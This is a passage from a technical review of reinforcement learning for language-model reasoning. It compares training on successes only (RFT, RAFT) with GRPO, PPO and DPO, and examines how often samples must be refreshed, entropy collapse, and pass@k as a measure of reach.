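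The two recipes differ in refresh interval, use of failures, value model and KL penalty, so their near-tie on GSM8K doesn't show which of these differences matter. Llama 2 was also weak by later standards. Its best score here was 53%. Before any reinforcement learning or RFT, the 4-billion-parameter model that Chaudhry used in 2026 solved 88% of the GSM8K problems he gave it.

### The same sampling with and without failures

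Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective by drawing new rollouts at every iteration for both RAFT and GRPO. The two objectives differed chiefly in whether they used incorrect responses. At each iteration, the researchers sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems, from a pool of about 860,000 that ranged from school exercises to olympiad questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and measured average accuracy over 16 random responses per problem on three mathematics benchmarks.

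The study was published in April 2025 and revised in June, after every algorithm had been tuned again. It uses the name RAFT++ for RAFT with importance weights and clipping.

| Algorithm | Learns from | Qwen 7B, April | Qwen 7B, June | LLaMA 3B, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Successes | 49.9% | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Successes | 52.5% | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | Both | 51.8% | 52.5% | 26.9% |
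| GRPO | Both | 53.9% | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The untrained models scored 23.6% and 13.1%. On the Qwen model, GRPO led RAFT++ by 1.4 points in April and 0.2 in June. Tuning added 3.6 points to RAFT++ and 2.4 to GRPO, more than the gap between the two methods in either month. RAFT++, which adds importance weights and clipping to RAFT, beat plain RAFT by 3.8 points, so those additions also made a larger difference than learning from failures. PPO, which learns from failures and uses a value model to judge them, scored lower than RAFT++ on both models.

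Xiong and colleagues also ran a version of REINFORCE that skips any problem whose responses are all correct or all wrong. It scored 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO, even though it doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. Most of the benefit came from skipping the all-wrong problems, since skipping only the all-correct ones did little.

Training on successes alone came within a point of GRPO when it used fresh samples and a very large pool of problems. The study had no run with only one round of sampling, so it doesn't show how one-round RFT compares with GRPO.

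### Entropy collapse

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed sharply, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ policy fell much faster than GRPO's.

Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token. It is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when two tokens are equally likely, about 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%, and zero when one token is certain. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same reasoning every time, so new rollouts contain little that the model hasn't already trained on. Xiong and colleagues attribute the stall in RAFT++ to this problem, which researchers call entropy collapse.

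A likely cause is that, without a baseline, chance determines which of several correct solutions gains probability. That solution is then more likely to be sampled in the next batch and gain probability again, so over many updates the policy drifts towards a single way of answering.

Xiong and colleagues tested the link between entropy and the stall by loosening the clipping in RAFT++, a change they borrowed from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Under the usual limit of 1.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%, so the limit restricts unlikely tokens but not likely ones. Raising it to 1.28 let unlikely tokens rise further. On the LLaMA model, entropy then stayed steadier and RAFT++ did better in the later stages of training. Because they changed nothing else, this is better evidence than the curves alone that low entropy was slowing the model's improvement.

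Some loss of entropy is harmless, because a model's entropy falls as it becomes more confident in the right answer. The loss is a concern when the model's correct solutions become less varied.

### Other models and other tasks

Three further studies compare training on successes with training on successes and failures, and all three refresh the rollouts during training.

*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used the largest model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, as well as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It trained both for about 5,000 updates on mathematics questions with whole-number answers, with the same data and infrastructure for every algorithm, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks.

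In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) used much smaller models and 1,800 GSM8K problems. Their success-only version of GRPO sets every negative advantage to zero and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a web browser from screenshots. A rollout on their hardest tasks can take up to 30 steps, and another AI model judges whether the agent succeeded. They compared RAFT++ with their own GRPO-based method on 1,167 tasks from websites the agents had not seen in training.

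| Study and model | Task | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B | GSM8K | 35.6% | 50.9% |
| Carrino and colleagues, Llama 1B | GSM8K | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 7B | Mathematics | 48.3% | 49.5% (GRPO), 51.2% (DAPO) |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 32B | Mathematics | 52.8% | 59.9% (DAPO) |
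| Bai and colleagues, Qwen 8B | Web tasks | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Bai and colleagues, Qwen 8B, reasoning version | Web tasks | 40.5% | 44.4% |

Failures help in every row, but by amounts that range from 0.4 to 15.3 points.

At 32 billion parameters the gap is 7.1 points, and it comes mostly from the hardest problems. On the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a difficult American school competition, DAPO scored 44.1% and 33.4% while RFT scored 29.9% and 19.1%. On the easier AMC competition, RFT was slightly ahead. RFT still achieved about 80% of the best method's improvement, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a strong baseline because it is simple. They suggest that failures matter more in larger models, which already remember correct material well. However, their two models differ in more than size, since only the smaller one specialises in mathematics. Entropy fell under success-only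 training, as in Xiong and colleagues' runs, but rose under DAPO.

The same study tested whether learning from failures requires a reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers' own method, NFT (Negative-aware Fine-Tuning), starts from the fact that the old model is a mixture of two distributions, one over right responses and one over wrong ones:

π_old(y) = p × (distribution over right responses) + (1 − p) × (distribution over wrong responses)

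RFT trains the model π to match the first. If π did match it, the second would have to be

(π_old(y) − p π(y)) ÷ (1 − p)

NFT uses maximum likelihood, as ordinary fine-tuning does, to fit π to the right responses and this expression to the wrong ones. Making a wrong response more likely under the expression makes it less likely under π. With a suitable weight on each problem, the first update after sampling is identical to GRPO's. NFT scored 51.7% at 7 billion parameters and 59.2% at 32 billion, about the same as DAPO. Training on the wrong responses therefore accounts for the gap, regardless of whether the method is called supervised or reinforcement learning.

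Results for the smallest models were inconsistent. Carrino and colleagues also ran RAFT, and their 0.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.5% to 14.1%. Their reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the required format, and as they describe it, RAFT keeps the highest-scoring of eight responses to each problem. It would therefore train on a wrong answer whenever all eight were wrong, which may explain the drop. By contrast, Samineni and colleagues found that success-only training was the best method on Countdown for a model of the same size. Neither result is a good guide to larger models, and Carrino and colleagues found almost no gap between the methods at 1.5 billion parameters.

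Training only on successes never makes failed behavior less likely, and this weakness is clearest on web tasks. Failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps against 5.1 for successful ones, mostly because the agent ran out of steps without doing anything obviously wrong. Bai and colleagues' agent with built-in reasoning solved 11.3% of the hardest tasks when it also learned from failures, and 5.2% with RAFT++, which learns only from successes. Their method also changes how the loss treats long attempts, but this change shortened the attempts without affecting the success rate, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. They ran each configuration once. An earlier system that also trained only on successes, but paused to refresh its samples, had reached 42.9% with the same non-reasoning model that scored 39.3% under RAFT++, so the training system can matter nearly as much as the learning rule.

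*HexIt* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a model that learns to cut three-dimensional solids into blocks for engineering simulations. Expert iteration, which trained only on successful episodes, improved the model, while several policy-gradient methods, including PPO and GRPO, all made it worse with the same number of episodes and updates. Matching the budget this way can favour one side, because 1,000 updates on each batch of episodes suits fine-tuning on a fixed dataset but takes a policy gradient far from the policy that produced the samples. PPO and GRPO collapsed under this schedule, and they still made the model worse with a safeguard that stopped training after 20 updates, so the number of updates does not fully explain the result. The test was small, used one starting model, and involved no language reasoning.

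*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares two supervised methods for software engineering at similar compute, giving the rejection-sampling baseline about 272 GPU-hours, roughly 20% more than the method under test. Those hours covered four attempts by a 480-billion-parameter teacher at each training task, and a 32-billion-parameter student then trained on the shortest successful attempt. The teacher solved only 34.3% of the tasks at least once, so the baseline had no training examples for the rest. The comparison does not include an online RL run with the same budget, which would have shown whether the student could make progress on the unsolved tasks by training on its own attempts.

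### One round of sampling against three hundred

In Chaudhry's experiment, unlike in the other studies, RFT samples only once, before training starts. Each problem applies a chain of operations to a range of whole numbers. One example is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones and then the multiples of 8, square each, reverse the digits of each square, and find the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652. A program can generate an unlimited number of these problems and compute their exact answers.

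He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of problems. The easy and mixed sets had 100 problems each, and the curated set was the 73 mixed problems from his test of GRPO's filter. On the easy and mixed sets, each method used 19,200 rollouts. RFT drew them all at the start, while GRPO drew 64 at each of its 300 updates. For each RFT set, he tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes, which took 27 training runs in all. He did not tune GRPO and used settings from an earlier study. The table gives greedy accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 67.3%.

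| Training problems | One-round RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

RFT hardly improved on the starting model, so GRPO's lead over RFT is nearly as large as its gain over the starting model. Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the test problems. The starting model solved 29% of them, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. On the easiest third, every trained model scored between 92% and 97%.

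RFT did help when the model sampled its answers at random, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Much of this gain may come from clearer presentation of answers. Chaudhry used GRPO to train one model on a reward for stating a final answer clearly, whether or not it was right, and its sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%. A model trained on random rewards dropped to 33.6%. The format reward also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.0% to 93.2%, as high as that of the models trained with GRPO for correctness. GSM8K is too easy to distinguish better reasoning from learning to finish answers properly.

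To see how much of the gap comes from stale samples, Chaudhry added an iterated RFT run on the curated problems. It had three rounds of 64 responses per problem, with the second and third rounds sampled from the model trained in the previous round. The run scored 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. It also made more updates and trained on more responses than one-round RFT, so fresher samples may explain only part of the gain. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's training on failed responses, its 300 refreshes compared with three, its higher learning rate or its larger number of rollouts, and the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

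Every response was limited to 4,352 tokens, and a response that reached the limit counted as wrong. This affected GRPO more because its models wrote longer answers. On the mixed set, 8.7% of GRPO's test answers hit the limit, against 2.0% for RFT. Chaudhry recalculated each lead on the assumption least favourable to GRPO, counting every cut-off RFT answer as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, and GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer and harder problems, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, and he draws no conclusion from those scores. When he doubled the limit for four of the models, GRPO's lead on the curated set rose to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

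Chaudhry wrote down his predictions and his criterion for success before the first training run, which guards against choosing the best-looking comparison afterward. The comparison on the curated problems met that criterion, but RFT had only 14,016 rollouts there to GRPO's 19,200. He added the comparisons with equal rollouts, on the easy and mixed problems, and the iterated run after he had seen the test results, so this safeguard doesn't cover them.

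He also notes that the experiment covers one artificial task and one model, and that he trained only a small add-on to the model's parameters (a technique called LoRA). Scoring the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by as much as 2.3 points, which is close to the gain from iterated RFT and to the differences between RFT's training sets. The leads of 8 to 11 points are much larger than that variation. He thinks his RFT may be weaker than it needs to be, because it kept every correct response and so trained mostly on easy problems. Capping the number of responses per problem might have narrowed the gap.

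### What the two methods cost

Chaudhry also metered the computing time. The figures are GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 processors, for all three runs of each method together.

| Method and problems | Training | Tuning | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, easy | 21.3 | 30.1 | 1.8 | 53.1 |
| GRPO, easy | 15.5 | none | 3.0 | 18.5 |
| RFT, mixed | 7.0 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 31.0 |
| GRPO, mixed | 27.1 | none | 5.0 | 32.0 |
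| RFT, curated | 5.9 | 18.5 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 25.1 | none | 4.4 | 29.4 |
| Iterated RFT, curated | 8.0 | none | 1.9 | 9.8 |

On the mixed problems, RFT's final training runs took about a quarter of the time that GRPO's did, but the totals are nearly equal once the search for good settings and the evaluation are included. Neither comparison is quite fair. GRPO's training time includes generating its rollouts, while RFT's excludes them because all the RFT runs shared one batch of samples that Chaudhry counted separately. Generating that batch took at most 40.6 GPU-hours, the part of his total that the table and two control runs don't account for, which also includes other work such as discarded runs. The table also omits any GPU time spent finding GRPO's settings, which came from an earlier study. A developer who already knows good settings for RFT would save most of its GPU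 time.

On the easy problems, RFT's training alone processed 47.2 million tokens, compared with 12.4 million for GRPO's. The starting model solved these problems so often that RFT kept 13,834 responses, and the best settings used eight passes over them.

Iterated RFT, with the same settings as the one-round runs, used the least compute, at less than 10 GPU-hours. It scored higher than any of the one-round runs, but only 0.5 points above RFT on the mixed problems, which is well within the noise between machines. GRPO on the curated problems used three times as much compute as iterated RFT and scored 7.7 points higher.

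### Why the two sets of results seem to disagree

Xiong and colleagues found that training only on successful responses came within a point of GRPO, while Chaudhry found that it lagged by 8 to 11 points. The two studies tested different methods under the name "rejection sampling". Xiong and colleagues' RAFT drew new responses from the current model at every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's RFT trained for thousands of updates on responses from the initial model.

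Xiong and colleagues' models also trained on a steady stream of new problems, while Chaudhry's trained on at most 100. RFT made four or eight passes over correct answers to those problems, which makes the answers easy to memorise. GRPO also reused the problems, but with new attempts each time.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the difference in results. Xiong and colleagues scored randomly sampled responses and Chaudhry scored mainly greedy ones, but GRPO's lead in Chaudhry's experiment was larger on sampled responses. On the mixed problems, GRPO scored 77.1% and RFT scored 54.4%.

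Chaudhry says his results don't contradict the earlier ones, since he never tested an RFT that resamples at every step. In his iterated run, three refreshes recovered about 30% of the gap, which falls between the two findings. Neither study varies the refresh interval over its full range on one task, so they don't show how many refreshes success-only training needs to catch up with GRPO, or whether it would catch up at all with only 100 problems to learn from.

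## How often the samples must be refreshed

Other researchers have varied the refresh interval from a single update to the entire training run, a far wider range than Chaudhry's three rounds, while keeping the objective and the problems the same.

### One objective at several refresh rates

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, mainly with DPO. DPO raises the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one, measured against a reference copy of the model. Its loss works for any pair of responses, whichever model wrote them, so DPO can train on old samples without importance weights.

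For mathematics, the model wrote several answers to each problem and a verifier marked each one right or wrong. The researchers paired a random right answer with a random wrong one, and skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong. For open-ended requests, they took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, a network that predicts people's preferences, scored the answers, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

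The runs differed in how often the researchers copied the newly trained parameters to the model that generates answers. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two benchmarks where a version of GPT-4 judges open-ended answers.

| Training | Refresh of samples | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3 | 32.0 |
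| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO | Every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2 | 59.1 |

On Math500, training on one fixed set of samples raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and refreshing the samples every 100 updates raised it by 11.5. More frequent refreshing brought no further gain. The three refreshed DPO runs differ by at most 1.7 points on Math500 and 0.3 on NuminaMath. Each Math500 score has a standard error of about 1.2. The standard errors are calculated from 50 answers per problem, so they don't include variation between training runs.

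On open-ended requests, the fixed samples achieved only 46% of the online gain on AlpacaEval and 24% on Arena-Hard. One likely reason is that new answers can keep scoring higher than the best old ones under a reward model, whereas an answer in mathematics is either right or wrong. The prompt set was also small. Its 1,000 prompts last about 32 updates, so a full run of 1,500 updates passes over them about 47 times, and an offline run reuses the same answers on every pass. This may also explain why refreshing every 100 updates was unstable here. Some of the online gain may reflect the reward model's bias toward long answers, although the researchers corrected for length when they chose which version of each model to test.

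In some runs, they replaced DPO's reference model as well as the samples whenever they updated the generating model. When they left the reference unchanged during online training on mathematics, the answers could become very short, and the reward fell. Part of the benefit of refreshing may therefore come from the newer reference rather than the newer samples.

The result on mathematics matters for efficiency because the generating model doesn't change between refreshes. It can generate answers to all the prompts for the next 100 updates in parallel, on whatever machines are free, while training continues. Refreshing every 100 updates also removes 99% of the parameter transfers between the two copies of the model. The number of rollouts stays the same, so the efficiency gain comes from less waiting and copying.

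### GRPO on ageing samples

GRPO estimates the gradient for the current policy, so samples from an older policy need a correction. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) tested the effect of this correction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K for 100 updates, with three runs per setting. When the policy generating the samples was refreshed every 64 updates, GRPO without any correction finished at 74% to 78% accuracy. With a refresh every 96 updates, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs. Adding importance weights capped at 2 raised final accuracy to between 76% and 79%.

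Pan accidentally ran GRPO without its correction. The training software should have compared the current policy's probabilities with those of the policy that wrote the samples, but it recomputed both from the current policy. The importance ratio was therefore always 1, and clipping never took effect. This and other errors made Pan's own method look better than capped importance weights. After the errors were fixed, the two methods performed equally in the same software, although Pan's method still led by 7 to 10 points in a separate, simpler training program. A study can therefore report that GRPO fails on old samples even though its correction never ran.

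*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares corrections for stale samples with a 1-billion-parameter model, also on GSM8K. Each batch of rollouts was used for 32 successive updates. Training on fresh samples reached 52.6% accuracy, and two methods that clip the importance ratio reached 52.1% to 53.8%. Using the stale samples without correction gave 48.1% to 49.1%, and importance weights without clipping gave 46.3% to 48.0%. Xiong and colleagues had found the same ranking with RAFT, where unclipped weights did worse than no weights.

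The number of updates since a sample was generated is only a rough measure of how stale it is, because larger updates change the policy more. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the refresh interval and the learning rate. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using GRPO without extra corrections for staleness. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. The results were identical for both models.

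| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Doubling the refresh interval from 8 to 16 updates halved the highest stable learning rate. The standard optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every update, so the interval multiplied by the learning rate measures how far the policy can drift before its samples are replaced. In these runs, that product had to stay below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for training to remain stable.

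Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the time, so a smaller learning rate may only postpone a collapse, and a short run that looks healthy is weak evidence that its settings are stable. With a refresh every 32 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, but at 8 × 10⁻⁸ it was still improving after about 1,400.

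The threshold itself doesn't carry over to other setups. Pan's uncorrected runs with a 64-update interval had a product 40 times the one at which Song and colleagues' models collapsed, but those runs still got through all 100 updates. Pan used a different model, easier problems and a small KL penalty, any of which could slow the drift.

Stale samples can also harm training without causing it to collapse. *BAPO* (2025) reports that the policy's entropy falls faster under GRPO when the samples are older. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model fell as updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. This happened with GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO, although all three limit the importance ratio.

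### A thousand updates between refreshes

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested much longer intervals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 4,096 updates and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. When they refreshed the samples every 1,024 updates and used the usual clipping, the policy moved so far from the one that generated the samples that clipping kept a growing share of the tokens from contributing to updates, and accuracy levelled off early. When they raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 5 and removed the lower limit, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

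They traced the collapse to wrong responses. Suppose a wrong solution opens with an approach that the model has since learned to avoid. The opening is now very unlikely, but the rest of the solution may still follow naturally from it. Because GRPO computes a separate importance ratio for each token, the later tokens then have ordinary ratios, and GRPO keeps lowering their probabilities even though the current model would almost never reach that point.

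Experiments that removed different parts of the wrong responses from training confirmed this. Some tokens had become less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the old policy wrote them. Removing only these tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the text after the first one did. The final method, μ-GRPO, keeps the loose limits and discards any wrong response that contains such a token.

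| Updates between refreshes | Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | GRPO | 47.3% |
| 1,024 | GRPO | 41.8% |
| 512 | μ-GRPO | 47.3% |
| 1,024 | μ-GRPO | 48.0% |
| 2,048 | μ-GRPO | 46.1% |
| 4,096 (one round of sampling) | μ-GRPO | 45.7% |

In the table, standard GRPO lost 5.5 points when it refreshed its samples every 1,024 updates instead of every 4, and handling wrong responses better recovered the full loss. Never refreshing the samples still scored 2.3 points below the best interval. No correction can close that gap if it comes from solutions and mistakes that the starting model never produced.

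Sampling in four rounds instead of 1,024 cut the training time for this model from 23.7 to 18.1 hours. On a programming task, the time fell from 98.9 to 45.7 hours with nearly the same accuracy (38.6%, against 39.3% for GRPO). With Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose base model, the time fell by more than half, but accuracy dropped from 50.3% to 48.2%. For the mathematics results, Tian and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its average score on the same benchmarks. This inflates every method's scores and can hide a collapse late in training.

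### Losses that need no importance weights

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid importance weights by training towards a condition that any set of samples can test. For each response to a prompt, their method (GGPO) computes an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β × log(current probability ÷ reference probability)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The policy that best balances reward against drift gives every response to a prompt the same adjusted reward. With β = 0.5, for example, a right answer and a wrong one have equal adjusted rewards when training has multiplied the right answer's probability by e², or about 7.4, relative to the wrong one's. The GGPO loss measures how unequal the adjusted rewards in a group are, and is zero when they all match. This condition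 doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses, but the loss can test it only on sampled responses.

Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics with 8 to 128 updates between sample refreshes. GGPO kept its accuracy across that range, while the accuracy of GRPO and an earlier method of the same type, AGRO, fell. At 128 updates, capped importance weights improved GRPO, but GGPO still did better. When the rollouts were never refreshed, GGPO had the highest accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test at every check from 160 updates onwards.

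Updating the reference model mattered at least as much as refreshing the samples. With samples refreshed every 8 updates, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6% on five benchmarks when the researchers replaced the reference with the current model every 160 updates, and 33.0% when they kept the original reference. Later references help because training falls far short of a perfect fit. With the researchers' β of 0.01, a perfect fit would multiply the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰ in one round.

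This complicates their comparison with GRPO, which scored 42.6% with the same 8-update interval. Their version of GRPO kept its original reference, which may explain part of the 3.9-point lead. It also strengthens the suspicion that newer references, as well as newer samples, helped the DPO runs that refreshed.

### Replaying old rollouts

A training run can also reuse old rollouts. Generating rollouts takes most of the computing time in GRPO, and the standard procedure uses each one for a single update. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store past rollouts and add some to each new batch. They favour rollouts with large advantages, such as the only right answer in a group of wrong ones, because those provide the strongest signal and are rare in fresh batches.

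Experiments on Qwen3 base models suggest that stored rollouts stay useful for only a short time. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, deleting rollouts after 10 updates gave an average accuracy of 16.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.3% when they were kept for 60 updates and 15.8% for GRPO without replay. These are single runs, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

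The mix of old and new rollouts also mattered. The full method keeps every fresh rollout and adds half as many old ones. Simpler versions drew the whole batch from a pool of fresh and stored rollouts. With the 4-billion-parameter model, these scored 0.8 and 1.8 points below GRPO without replay. The full method scored 1.7 points above it, at 29.4% against 27.8%, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

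Replay reduces the computation needed for generation but increases the computation needed for training, since each update processes 1.5 times as many rollouts. When the researchers matched training computation, replay led by 0.75 points on four competition benchmarks at 4 billion parameters. A single run at 8 billion parameters showed no gain, and no run went beyond 200 updates. So far, this kind of replay offers a modest saving but doesn't replace frequent sampling.

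### Training on one fixed dataset

Lu and colleagues argue most strongly for never refreshing the samples. Before the offline stage, they had fine-tuned PCL-Reasoner on about 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it was already strong. For this stage, they chose problems on which DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged at least 32,000 tokens and were not all correct. They then trained PCL-Reasoner for 800 updates on 30,215 solutions it had written itself, about 3.4 passes over the data.

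The loss multiplies each solution's reward, 1 or −1, by the average probability of its tokens. Because it uses the probability instead of its logarithm, the push against a wrong solution weakens as that solution becomes less likely. This mildly limits the repeated suppression that made GRPO collapse over long intervals between refreshes.

| Measure | Before offline stage | After offline stage |
|---|---|---|
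| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 | 22,535 | 30,560 |
| Tokens per answer, AIME 2025 | 25,993 | 39,835 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gains were about one and a half problems on the 2024 exam and less than half a problem on the 2025 exam. Answers became 36% and 53% longer, respectively, which makes the model more expensive to use. Most of the improvement came on questions that took more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning, the kind the training set was weighted towards.

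Lu and colleagues argue that offline training is more stable than GRPO, because the samples cannot deteriorate along with the model, and more efficient, because generation can run at full speed without waiting for training. One set of samples can also be reused to try many different losses and learning rates. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper has no online run to test them against. It does list scores of 82.2% and 73.3% for Skywork-OR1-32B, a model of the same size that other developers trained with online RL. PCL-Reasoner had already passed both scores before its offline stage, so the comparison is not evidence for or against the offline method. Lu and colleagues accept that a fixed dataset limits what the model can learn, and recommend offline training mainly for models that are already strong.

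Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, also started from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, but trained it on pairs of right and wrong answers written by DeepSeek-R1. Because these samples come from a different model, they are off-policy from the first update. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 75.8% to 78.5% but cut the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.8% to 59.7%. The researchers blamed DPO's preference for long answers. They switched to a version that gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that exceeds the length of the shorter one, which raised the average over five benchmarks from 71.6% to 74.9%. Most of that gain came from a 10.1-point rise on Arena-Hard. AIME 2024 rose by only 1.7 points, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, didn't change. This study has no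 online run either.

Li (2025) tested whether cheap offline methods could replace online RL and concluded that they probably can't. Li tried changes to the prompt and variants of DFT, a form of fine-tuning that gives more weight to tokens the model already considers likely. The DFT variants matched an offline version of reinforcement learning, but Li judged them unpromising in practice. In the prompting experiments, a base model given one worked example scored 76.6% on Math500, but only 63.8% if it could keep writing after it had answered. An offline method could therefore appear to gain many points over a badly prompted baseline by teaching the model to stop, much as Chaudhry's format reward raised scores without rewarding correct answers.

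### How old the samples can be

On mathematics, samples up to about 100 updates old reduced accuracy little or not at all in these tests when the objective could tolerate them, as DPO, GGPO and GRPO with capped importance weights did. μ-GRPO's treatment of wrong responses raised the limit to about 1,000 updates. Never refreshing the samples lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with μ-GRPO and about 5 points with DPO. On open-ended requests, the longest interval that worked with DPO was 10 updates, and never refreshing lost more than half of the gain.

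Samples should need refreshing less often when the starting model is strong. The model's first batch already contains correct answers to most problems, and a small change in its policy is enough to improve it, so the samples go out of date slowly. PCL-Reasoner is consistent with this, since it started above 84% on AIME and used a low learning rate. But without an online run from the same starting point, nobody knows how much refreshing the samples would have improved the results.

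Long responses should make old samples less useful, because small changes in token probabilities compound. Zhang and Zhang's mathematical guarantee for the final policy requires β to grow in proportion to the maximum response length, so the policy may move less between references when responses are longer. PCL-Reasoner improved through offline training on answers of tens of thousands of tokens, so old samples can still help when responses are long, at least with a loss that averages over tokens. Most of the other experiments used much shorter answers, and none of them varied only the length.

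Nearly all these experiments train on failures as well as successes, so they are weaker evidence about RFT, which trains only on successes. The collapses that Tian, Xie and Wei analysed came from repeatedly lowering the probability of old wrong responses, so RFT should be safer when samples are refreshed rarely. One-round RFT does make thousands of updates on the same samples without collapsing, but those samples lack the solutions that only an improved model would produce. *DeepSeekMath* shows the effect of this. Its version of RFT that sampled from the current policy matched ordinary RFT early in training and did much better later.

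## Whether online exploration finds solutions the starting model could not

The main argument for online RL is that the policy changes during training and can reach solutions that the starting model never samples, which one-round RFT therefore cannot train on. The argument is much weaker if online RL mostly raises the frequency of solutions that the starting model already finds occasionally, because a large enough batch from that model would give RFT the same solutions. Researchers call this effect "sharpening", as opposed to expanding what the model can solve.

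### Measuring reach with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 1 it equals the average pass rate, and at large k it approaches the share of problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the starting model has a pass rate of 10% on eight of them and zero on the other two. The table compares the starting model with three models that training might produce.

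| Model | Pass rates on the ten problems | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% on eight, 0 on two | 8% | 46% | 80% |
| Sharpened | 70% on eight, 0 on two | 56% | 80% | 80% |
| Narrowed | 80% on seven, 0 on three | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Expanded | 70% on eight, 5% on two | 57% | 87% | 99% |

With one attempt per problem, the three trained models perform almost the same. With 64 attempts, the sharpened model solves as many problems as the starting model, the narrowed model solves one fewer, and the expanded model solves nearly all of them.

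To plot a whole curve, researchers sample n responses to each problem and count the c correct ones. The chance that k responses picked from those n include a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 64 responses are correct, pass@8 for that problem is about 24%. When k equals n, the formula only records whether any response was correct, so the far end of a curve can depend on single successes.

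### Evidence that training only sharpens

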